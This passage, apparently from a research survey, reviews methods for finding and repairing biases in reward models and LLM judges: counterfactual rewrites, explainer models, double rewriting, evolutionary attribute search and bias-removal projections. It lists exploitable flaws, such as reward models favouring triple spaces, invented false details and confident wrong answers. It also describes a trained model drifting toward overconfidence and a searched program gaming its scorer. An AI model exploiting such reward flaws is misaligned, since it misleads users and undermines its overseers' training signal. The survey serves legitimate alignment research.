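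The controlled runs are much better evidence than the 2025 regression, because only the base model changes between them, but they have limits. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, so training all the weights might have removed the gap sooner. They also measured the gap on a single prompt. When they added a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the Llama model was still there after 106,000 preferences. The 100,000 figure therefore describes one pair of base models and isn't a general estimate of how much data it takes to override pretraining.

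## Rewriting answers until a reward model changes its preference

Once a reward model has scored every one-token answer, looking up an answer with a given score is easy, but choosing which score to target is harder. Because a reward model's scores have no meaning on their own, the natural target is the score of another answer to the same prompt. A search can rewrite one of the two answers until the reward model's preference changes, and the edits that changed it may explain the original preference.

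### The competing answer as the target

The standard training loss for reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that a person prefers A is 0.82. If a rewrite lowers A's score to 1.0, the probability falls to 0.62. If it lowers A's score to 0.4, the probability falls to 0.48, and the reward model's preference changes to B. The preference changes when A's score falls below B's, so the search's target is a threshold of 0.5. If both original scores were 7 points higher, the threshold would be 7.5.

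Scores for different prompts are still somewhat comparable in practice, although there is no rule for what score a good answer to a new prompt should get. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged, but the mean human rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the raw scores carry some information about quality across prompts.

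### Rewriting along fifteen attributes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, call the answer with the higher score the chosen answer, y⁺, and the other one the rejected answer, y⁻, whatever people think of them. A rewritten answer, marked with a prime, is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference:

$$R(x,y^{+\prime}) < R(x,y^-) \quad\text{or}\quad R(x,y^{-\prime}) > R(x,y^+)$$

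A rewrite that leaves the reward model's preference unchanged is a semifactual. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for advice on school exams. Rewriting the chosen answer to encourage cheating reverses the preference, so that rewrite is a counterfactual. Making the answer vague lowers its score, but the reward model still prefers it to the rejected answer, so that rewrite is a semifactual.

The language model GPT-4o writes the new answers along fifteen attributes, which include clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity:

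1. GPT-4o reads the prompt, both answers and their scores, and lists the words in one answer that are relevant to each attribute.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites that answer around the listed words. It makes a chosen answer worse on the attribute and a rejected answer better.
3. The reward model scores the thirty rewrites, fifteen for each answer.

The method needs only black-box access, but it doesn't use the new scores to improve the rewrites. If none of the thirty rewrites changes the preference, a slightly different one still might.

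Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets contain short chatbot answers, one on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. The third, HelpSteer2, has much longer answers. The baselines were Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce variants of a text, and GPT-4o prompted to make random changes. The table shows the percentage of comparisons for which each method found at least one counterfactual.

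| Dataset | Method | For the chosen answer | For the rejected answer | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Polyjuice | 74 | 40 | 26 |
| Harmless | Random changes | 64 | 38 | 22 |
| Harmless | Attributes | 76 | 85 | 69 |
| Helpful | Polyjuice | 97 | 14 | 13 |
| Helpful | Random changes | 84 | 23 | 21 |
| Helpful | Attributes | 81 | 98 | 80 |
| HelpSteer2 | Random changes | 86 | 5 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Attributes | 83 | 39 | 33 |

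The baselines do about as well as the attribute method on chosen answers, since almost any careless change makes a good answer worse. The attribute method does better on rejected answers, which only it is designed to improve. The comparison shows that asking for a better answer helps, but not whether naming an attribute helps. A baseline with fifteen requests for a better answer, none mentioning attributes, would have tested this.

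The attribute rewrites were closer in meaning to the originals than the rewrites from either baseline on all three datasets. But on the helpful dataset, they changed slightly more of the wording than both baselines did.

The attributes may matter less than they seem to. The rewriting prompt names an attribute, but it also tells GPT-4o to make the answer better or worse than its competitor overall. In one variant of the prompt, Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to centre the changes on the listed words. With this variant, only 13% of comparisons in the helpful dataset had a semifactual for both answers, compared with 74% for the standard prompt. In the other 87%, all fifteen rewrites of at least one answer reversed the preference, whichever attribute the prompt named.

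### From single comparisons to a profile of the model

Jiang and colleagues describe a reward model's general behaviour by its flip rate for each attribute, the share of comparisons in which the rewrite for that attribute reverses the model's preference. They drew 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which all three reward models had the same preference, and gave all three the same rewrites.

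On the harmless dataset, the reward model v2 behaved differently from the other two. Its preference changed most often when a rewrite made the chosen answer more harmful, more willing to answer the question, less careful with private information or less neutral. Its flip rates for chosen answers had rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of only 0.16 and 0.10 with those of the other two models, whose flip rates correlated with each other at 0.68. Only v2 had this dataset in its training data, so the method found an expected difference.

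Flip rates also depend on how far apart the original scores are. Suppose a loss of clarity lowers the preferred answer's score by 1.0 point under each of two reward models. If the original gap is 0.8 under one model and 3.0 under the other, only the first changes its preference, although both respond equally to clarity. When GPT-4o improved the rejected answers in HelpSteer2, pythia, the largest of the three models, had much higher flip rates than the other two on every attribute. Jiang and colleagues call it more sensitive, but smaller gaps between its scores could have the same effect. Dividing each change in score by the original gap, or by the spread of the model's scores, would help to distinguish these explanations.

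The flip rate can also hide a fault in the reward model. One prompt in the harmless dataset concerns betting on dog fights, and v2 correctly preferred the answer that avoided the question. When GPT-4o made that answer disrespectful, its score rose. The preference stayed the same, so the rewrite counts as a semifactual and, in the flip rate, as evidence that politeness hardly matters. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that semifactuals include rewrites that move the score in the unexpected direction.

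They followed up this case with a larger test. Many answers in the harmless dataset avoid a question by saying something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o had often made them less polite by inserting "the hell". In 110 such cases, pythia scored the rude version higher 75% of the time, v2 56% and the remaining small model 51%. Two stronger reward models with 8 billion parameters did so 30% and 15% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence about a single attribute, because the edit adds nearly the same two words each time and barely changes length or content.

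### Explanations written by a trained model

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a preference that isn't on it, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider such attributes too coarse. In *RewardExplainer*, they train a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt with a higher-scored and a lower-scored answer and write short descriptions, called mechanisms, of what the reward model may have rewarded. One mechanism is "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

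Each mechanism m then faces a test in two directions. Another language model adds m to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removes m from the higher-scored answer, which should lower its score:

$$R(x,y^L_{+m}) > R(x,y^L) \quad\text{and}\quad R(x,y^H_{-m}) < R(x,y^H)$$

The explainer first learns to imitate about 4,800 sets of mechanisms written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 new pairs and learns to prefer those that pass in both directions. After training, it can explain a new pair without any rewriting.

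He and colleagues evaluated three mechanisms for each of 300 unseen pairs. For a reward model called FsfairX, the best explainer's mechanisms passed in both directions 48% of the time, compared with 32% before it learned from test results and 36% for GPT-4o when asked directly. Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list passed 21% of the time, but this isn't a fair measure of their method, because GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair by reading the answers, whereas the original method tries all fifteen and reports which ones change the preference.

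The best explainer's 48% pass rate also needs a baseline. An irrelevant edit would pass both tests 25% of the time if it were equally likely to raise or lower the score and the results of the two tests were independent. He and colleagues made random edits only to compare the quality of rewrites, so the true pass rate of an irrelevant edit is unknown.

Any change in the right direction counts as a success, even if it is too small to reverse the preference. In one example, the question is how many legs a MacBook has. The answer that it has none scores 3.61, and the answer that it typically has four scores −3.13. All three mechanisms for this pair pass in both directions, but the largest change is 5.73 points, less than the 6.73 needed to reverse the preference. Across the four pairs for which He and colleagues print every score change, all 24 edits pass, but only four would have reversed the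 preference. Jiang and colleagues would class the other twenty as semifactuals. Unlike the flip rate, the looser test doesn't depend on the gap between the original scores, but it treats a change of 0.01 and a change of 5 as equally good evidence.

### Six mechanisms from fifty pairs

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 50 pairs of answers and kept a mechanism only if it passed in both directions and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with human raters. The language model GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results into six:

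- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or formal wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding uses or topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- adding numerical statements of uncertainty

Keeping only the pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters ties the mechanisms to cases where the model was probably wrong, but it also shrinks the sample. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, all six mechanisms came from about a dozen pairs. The list is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but not for estimating how common any of these faults is.

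Some of the mechanisms are also hard to separate from changes in an answer's substance. He and colleagues illustrate all six with rewrites of "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The rewrite for numerical uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt, which makes the answer worse as well as more cautious.

To debias the reward model, He and colleagues kept the answer people preferred and had GPT-4o add one of the mechanisms to the other answer. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rewritten answer contained the mechanism. For RM-Mistral-7B, they sampled 500 pairs for each of six mechanisms, and 775 of the 3,000 candidates remained after these checks and a length limit. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained the reward model further. As a control, they trained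 another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
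| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test whether superficial features distort a reward model's scores. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the total improvement. The targeted pairs made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but made very little difference for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than two points.

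These results show that the targeted pairs are useful training data. The results are weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because training a reward model to reject padding could help whether or not padding had influenced its earlier preferences. Training each reward model on pairs that target mechanisms found for a different model would have been a stricter test.

### What else the rewrite changed

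When a preference changes after a rewrite, the rewrite as a whole caused the change. We can attribute the change to clarity or politeness only if nothing else relevant changed, and the rewrites that He and colleagues print show how difficult it is to meet this condition.

One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scored answer describes the animals at length, says that they have wings or can fly, and only then adds that they cannot naturally fly. To make it more direct, the rewrite puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the score rises from 0.30 to 3.03. The rewrite also corrects a fact that the original had muddled, so greater correctness may have raised the score. The edit in the other direction moves the conclusion of a correct answer to the end while keeping nearly all the content, and the score falls from 7.06 to 5.75. This fall is smaller than the rise, but it is better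 evidence that the reward model scores direct answers higher.

For a prompt about waves on land, the mechanism is inviting the user to say which kind of wave they mean. In one answer, this invitation replaced an irrelevant question about the moon, and the score rose by 2.5. Deleting a similar invitation from the other answer lowered the score by only 0.3, so much of the larger change may come from removing the question about the moon.

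Testing in both directions excludes some errors. If a language model corrects typos whenever it rewrites an answer, the corrections raise the score in both tests, so the mechanism will probably fail the test where the score should drop. But this doesn't help when the unwanted change reverses along with the mechanism. Adding an explanation makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter, so this mechanism could pass both tests even if the reward model only favors longer answers.

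He and colleagues also ask for minimal edits around quoted evidence, and discard mechanisms that don't distinguish the two answers. On 50 pairs, two language models gave the rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10, although one of those models had written them. Jiang and colleagues control for less. They centre the edits on relevant words and measure how much the text changed, but they don't hold length or content fixed, and they prompt for a change in overall quality as well as in the attribute.

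Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for the side effects of rewriting by rewriting twice. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2-point rise to the first letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites, both without typos, correctly gives an effect of zero.

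They prove that the average of such differences is correct under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect. Jiang and colleagues' prompts violate the first assumption by design, because "better overall" and "worse overall" are side effects that depend on direction. Rewriting their answers a second time would not fix this. The method also estimates an average effect over many answers, so side effects may not cancel for a single pair.

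The correction can change conclusions about real reward models. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewriting than when they compared long and short answers in existing data. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also acknowledges that a prompted rewrite may change more than one aspect of a text, and recommends checking each kind of rewrite.

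Either of the two main methods could easily add a placebo, in which a language model rephrases each answer at the same length without changing any named attribute. If 15% of placebo rewrites and 40% of "less harmless" rewrites reversed the preference, the 25-point difference would be better evidence about harmlessness than the 40% alone.

### When a changed preference is a fault

Even if the attribute caused the reward model to change its preference, the new preference may be correct. Jiang and colleagues deliberately make the chosen answer worse, so a good reward model should often prefer the other answer afterwards.

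Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore count a failure only if a rewritten good answer is still good but scores below the bad one, or a rewritten bad answer is still bad but scores above the good one. Their baseline, attribute prompts, found failures among bad answers but not among good ones. Their own method uses the reward model during the search. A language model trained to give good answers proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the search picks one that keeps the reward low, also taking the token's probability into account. This needs no gradients from the reward model. Two other language models then judge whether the finished answer is still good.

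*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares models' preferences with people's. It uses double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collects three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, so reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

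## Language models that search for what a reward model overrates

When a search returns individual answers, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Some recent searches instead look for descriptions of features that a reward model may overrate, such as "triple spaces between words", and test each description on many answers. Language models propose the descriptions, edit answers to fit them, and revise the descriptions that look promising. These searches evolve descriptions, whereas Jon and Bojar's genetic algorithm evolved translations token by token.

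In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) applied this approach to Skywork-V2-8B. This reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 but last of ten in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

### Scoring a description

Wang and colleagues call each description an attribute. To score an attribute A, they take pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where y₁ has the attribute, y₀ lacks it, and the two are otherwise as similar as possible. They then calculate two averages:

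$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\bigr],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x,y_1,y_0)\bigr]$$

R(A) is the average change in reward between an answer without attribute A and the paired answer with it. J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. The attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. For example, if an attribute changes the reward by +2, +1, −0.5 and +1.5 in four pairs, R(A) is 1.0. If the judge prefers the answer with the attribute in one of those pairs and the answer without it in the other three, J(A) is 0.25, so the attribute is a bias.

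Wang and colleagues have a language model add the attribute to an existing answer and change as little else as possible. Comparing sampled answers with and without the attribute would be simpler, but a rare attribute might never appear in the sample. Their definition also calls for a second rewrite that removes the attribute, but they used the unedited answer instead because most of the sampled answers already lacked the attributes. This saves money but gives up the protection against side effects that Reber and colleagues' double rewriting offers. The final tests partly make up for this by using three rewriters from different companies, which are less likely to share the same side effects.

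### Proposing, selecting and revising

A reward model may have a bias on some topics and not on others, so each search covers one topic. Wang and colleagues wrote twenty, including Python debugging, workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models write the prompts for each. The search then works as follows:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
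2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and lists features that separate the high-scoring answers from the rest.
3. Another call groups about 250 of these suggestions by meaning and keeps 64.
4. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model and the judge compare the answers with and without it.
5. The search keeps the 16 most promising attributes.
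6. A language model writes four variations of each, and these 64 go back to step 4.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores, so the answers with the highest rewards look like the worst ones. This steers the language model towards features that people might dislike. The prompt doesn't mention reward models or bias, because the language model might then list biases already known from the literature.

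Step 5 has to balance a large rise in reward against a low win rate with the judge. After filtering out some of the worst attributes on each measure, the search favours those on or near the Pareto frontier. An attribute is on the frontier if no other attribute does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

If the search had kept only attributes that raised the reward, it would have dropped the line of variations that led to triple spaces. That line began with a typo in one sampled answer, which led the first round to include "minor spelling or typographical errors" (reward change −0.40, win rate 0.06). The next variation was repeated or doubled words (−0.76, 0.00). The reward model rightly scored both lower, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the judge disliked them so much. The search then tried extra spacing (0.91, 0.22), followed by triple spaces (0.41, 0.03).

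After five rounds, ten attributes remained for each topic. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with all three rewriters, corrected for the number of tests, and manually removed duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 attributes from seven of the twenty topics. On a third set of prompts, ten of the 17 had significant effects on both the reward and the judge's choices with at least two rewriters.

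### Biases of Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues first checked their method against earlier work on formatting. Of seven formatting features, the reward model favoured only bold text on 512 varied prompts. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The result on varied prompts roughly matches an earlier study of a different reward model. This comparison tests the measurement but not the search, because they supplied the seven features themselves.

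They tested the proposal step separately by planting biases. When an answer had an affirmative opening, section headings or lists, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same bonus from the score of a second copy that acted as judge. They also added random noise to both scores. The language model suggested the planted attribute most often when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. It also suggested the attribute when the bonus was small compared with the noise, so it may partly be guessing familiar biases instead of inferring them from the scores. Each setting had only ten trials.

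The table shows seven of the ten attributes that passed the final test. The ranges cover the three rewriters. The last column gives the share of ordinary sampled answers that already had the attribute.

| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% | 0% |
| Quotation from a named official, without a citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
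| Short clarifications in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% | 5.5% |
| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% | 33.1% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% | 0% |

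Triple spacing is the clearest case of overrating, because it adds nothing to an answer and makes it harder to read. Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all twenty topics. It raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 2.37 points on conspiracy theories and 2.31 on AI consciousness, but lowered it sharply on several other topics, including by 2.20 on Python debugging and 3.68 on workplace emails. The average change over the twenty topics was only 0.07 points, so a search over a general mixture of prompts would probably have missed the effect.

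The bias the search had found toward uncited quotations was real, but it was a special case of a broader one. When a user asked about a newspaper's supposed correction, the original answer said only that it couldn't provide such information. The rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, the inclusion of specific but false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answer with false details in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 means a 93% predicted probability that people prefer the answer with the invented details.

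Some of the other attributes may raise the reward simply because Skywork-V2-8B scores bare refusals so low that almost any relevant sentence helps. In the printed examples, the original answer is often a one-sentence refusal such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a professional, or a list of mistakes that get people caught, makes such an answer longer and more responsive. This explanation could be tested by adding a harmless sentence on the same topic and checking whether the reward also rises.

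It is also less clear that all these attributes are faults. Advice to see a professional may seem condescending to someone who asked about aircraft trails, but it could help someone in real distress. Unlike He and colleagues, who used human ratings, Wang and colleagues rely on one language model and their own final check. They do print examples so readers can judge for themselves.

The choice of rewriter also affects the results. The search used only GPT-5 mini as the rewriter. If the figures for each attribute follow the order in which the paper names the rewriters, the 17 attributes raised the reward by an average of 2.03 points with GPT-5 mini, 1.31 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.80 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini may make larger edits. The search may also have favoured attributes that worked well because of how GPT-5 mini writes, much as Huang and Baldwin's search favoured edits that their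 metrics overpenalized. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, the three changes were 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99. This attribute would have looked like the strongest bias with GPT-5 mini alone, but it failed the final test.

### Five rounds or one large batch

Wang and colleagues also tested whether revising attributes over several rounds works better than proposing many at once and keeping the best, which they call best-of-N. They compared three versions of the search, each with 320 attributes per topic. The last column shows the number of tests, calculated from the published settings, where trying one attribute on one prompt counts as one test.

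| Version | Attributes in each round | Total attributes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds | 64, 64, 64, 64, 64 | 320 | 9,216 |
| Three rounds | 64, 128, 128 | 320 | 9,216 |
| One round | 320 | 320 | 10,240 |

To compare the results, they add up the reward changes of the attributes that pass validation, counting similar attributes for less. With the attributes in descending order of R(A), the total is

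$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\bigl(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\bigr)$$

where eᵢ is a vector that represents the meaning of attribute i. Two attributes with reward changes of 2 and 1 get a total of 3 if their vectors are at right angles, but only 2.2 if their similarity is 0.8.

The five-round version did best, followed by the three-round version and then best-of-N. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed validation. They say firm conclusions would need more runs. The main search's most surprising result, triple spacing, came from the politics topic. The five-round version used the same settings, but politics isn't among the six topics, so repeating the search can apparently miss that result.

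Evolutionary search with language models is better known as a way to write programs, and several papers from 2026 question whether the evolution is necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple methods performed about as well as sophisticated systems in several domains. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared how many tokens each proposal uses. An evolutionary search shows the language model the current program and part of an archive of earlier ones, so each proposal uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent sample needs only the task description and uses 4,100 to 6,000. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

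Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, testing three evolutionary methods on five tasks with forty runs for each of the 15 combinations. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 combinations, including one where independent sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle, the advantage was 23–28%. The comparison stopped when the pool of independent samples ran out, while the evolutionary searches were still improving, so larger budgets might favour evolution more.

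These results don't carry over directly to attributes. Program search uses most of its tokens to write proposals, which ordinary code then scores. Wang and colleagues spend most of their money on the judge, which compares many pairs of answers for every attribute. Testing the same number of attributes therefore costs about the same in each version, and by the count above best-of-N had slightly more tests than the others. Their best-of-N also doesn't sample independently, because 256 of its 320 attributes are variations of the first 64, written without access to the scores of those 64. Wang and colleagues also want a varied set of attributes, while a program search needs only one good program.

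In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared the same three methods with different numbers of runs and found that the ranking often changed. On one task, the method that did worst with a single run did best with forty. Wang and colleagues' ranking of their three versions comes from single runs, so it is weak evidence for evolution even though the budgets were fair.

A stronger argument for several rounds is that they let the search follow the scores to attributes absent from the sampled answers. In the planted-bias test, the language model struggled to propose such attributes. None of the sampled answers about politics had triple spaces, yet the search went from a typo to triple spacing in three revisions. A large batch based on the sampled answers alone would have reached triple spacing only if an unguided variation had happened to suggest it.

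Searches over programs also find faults in the code that scores them. The best program for scheduling 300 database transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the advantage of the search method that found it fell from 406% to 2% at equal token counts. Such a program distorts their comparison, but it is what a search for biases would aim to find.

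### Biases in language-model judges

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to language models that act as judges. The search starts with seven known biases and a dataset of answer pairs, each with one better answer. In each round, a stronger language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answers to include one of the known biases, such as greater length. The judge under study then compares the pairs. When it chooses the worse answer, it must explain its choice and then elaborate. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.

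A judge's explanation of its choice may be wrong, so each suggested bias has to pass a separate test on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher rewrites every incorrect answer to include the new bias. If the judge then makes more errors than on the original pairs, the search adds the bias to the list for the next round. It runs for at most four rounds.

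Lai and colleagues tested seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found 14 to 48 biases in each. The table shows four of the seven.

| Judge | Biases found | Errors on original pairs | Average errors with the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |

The average increase over all seven judges was 6.9 percentage points. Some increase is inevitable, because a bias counts only if it raises the error rate, even by a single error, and the averages come from the same test that selected the biases. Wang and colleagues' method is stricter, with significance tests and a final set of prompts that played no part in the selection. But Lai and colleagues have a better standard of correctness because they use JudgeBench. A judge that prefers a wrong answer has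 made an error regardless of how another language model would rate the answers, provided the rewrite hasn't corrected the wrong one. Lai and colleagues report that neither changed answers nor added length explains their results.

They conclude that simple subjects are more vulnerable, because errors rose most in mathematics, where the judges had originally made the fewest. But random guessing could also produce this pattern. If the rewrites made the judges guess more often, error rates would move towards 50%, and the lowest would move furthest. Guessing could explain the rise in mathematics, where the average error rate went from 32% to 43%. It can't fully explain the rise in coding, from 47.5% to 54.3%, because guessing can't push an average above 50%. In coding, the rewrites seem to have made wrong answers attractive to the judges.

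Lai and colleagues also used the method, with manual review of the pairs, to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. Four of five strong language models did no better than chance on it.

### Comparison with direct measurement

Researchers can also choose a bias in advance and measure it. Fein and colleagues did this for five reward models, including the one that Wang and colleagues searched. To test for overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers known to be right or wrong. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

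This fits the search results on invented details. The reward model gives higher scores to answers that hide uncertainty in one study and to answers that supply false evidence in the other. The two studies used different prompts and edits, so their agreement makes it more likely that Skywork-V2-8B overvalues confident claims.

Wang and colleagues tell their rewriters to keep the length of an answer about the same, so their search is designed not to find a bias toward long or short answers. Fein and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a short correct answer (171 words on average) and with a long correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest of the five models preferred the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones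 preferred it less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old preference for long answers had gone too far. The search by Wang and colleagues also edits only answers, so it can't detect an effect of the order of options in a multiple-choice question, another bias that Fein and colleagues report.

Measuring each bias directly gives a clearer result, because the researchers control the edit and know which answer is correct. But they would not have found triple spacing this way unless someone had thought to test for it.

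### Repairing one bias at a time

Once a search has named a bias, a developer can try to remove it. Fein and colleagues do this inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a vector h before calculating the score. They average the vectors of answers with the unwanted feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p, and the repair removes the part of each vector that lies along it:

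$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The repair reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well for flattery and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models, which a single direction doesn't capture well. The repair requires access to the reward model's internal vectors, whereas a search can find a bias with only black-box access.

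Triple spacing would be hard to repair this way. Removing all sensitivity to spacing would stop the reward model from favouring triple spaces in answers about conspiracy theories, but it would also remove the correct penalty of 3.68 points in workplace emails. *BiasReducer* (2026) proposes a more flexible repair that learns directions for a list of attributes chosen in advance, then selects which ones to correct, and by how much, for each new dataset. A search could supply attributes for the list, and its results by topic would show where a correction is needed.

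Even a successful repair can make a trained language model worse. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 2 points for length, 2 for confidence and 1 for correctness, and a language model can produce three answers:

| Answer | Original score | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged, correct | 3 | 1 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Short, hedged, correct | 1 | 1 |

The correct long answer wins at first, but the wrong answer wins after the repair, even though the bonus for confidence hasn't changed. The length bias had been hiding the effect of the confidence bias.

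In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in real training. They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and did worse on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

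Lamparth and colleagues say that the penalty redirected training pressure from length to confidence. Another possible cause is that short answers have less room for hedges and reasoning. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens is large compared with the 1 to 3 points that most of Wang and colleagues' attributes add, so training strongly favored cutting both. The practical problem is the same either way, but a milder penalty might avoid it if brevity is the cause.

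The usual tests of a repair can't detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a repair as subtracting a feature's estimated contribution from the reward:

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here φ measures the feature, such as length, and g is its weight when a linear formula is fitted to the rewards on a set of test answers. After the repair, the weight for length on these answers is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so the repair always passes a test on these answers. But a language model trained on the repaired reward writes different answers, where the weights may differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the original test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true quality, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. None of the 30 published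 repair methods they surveyed reported enough evidence to make this distinction.

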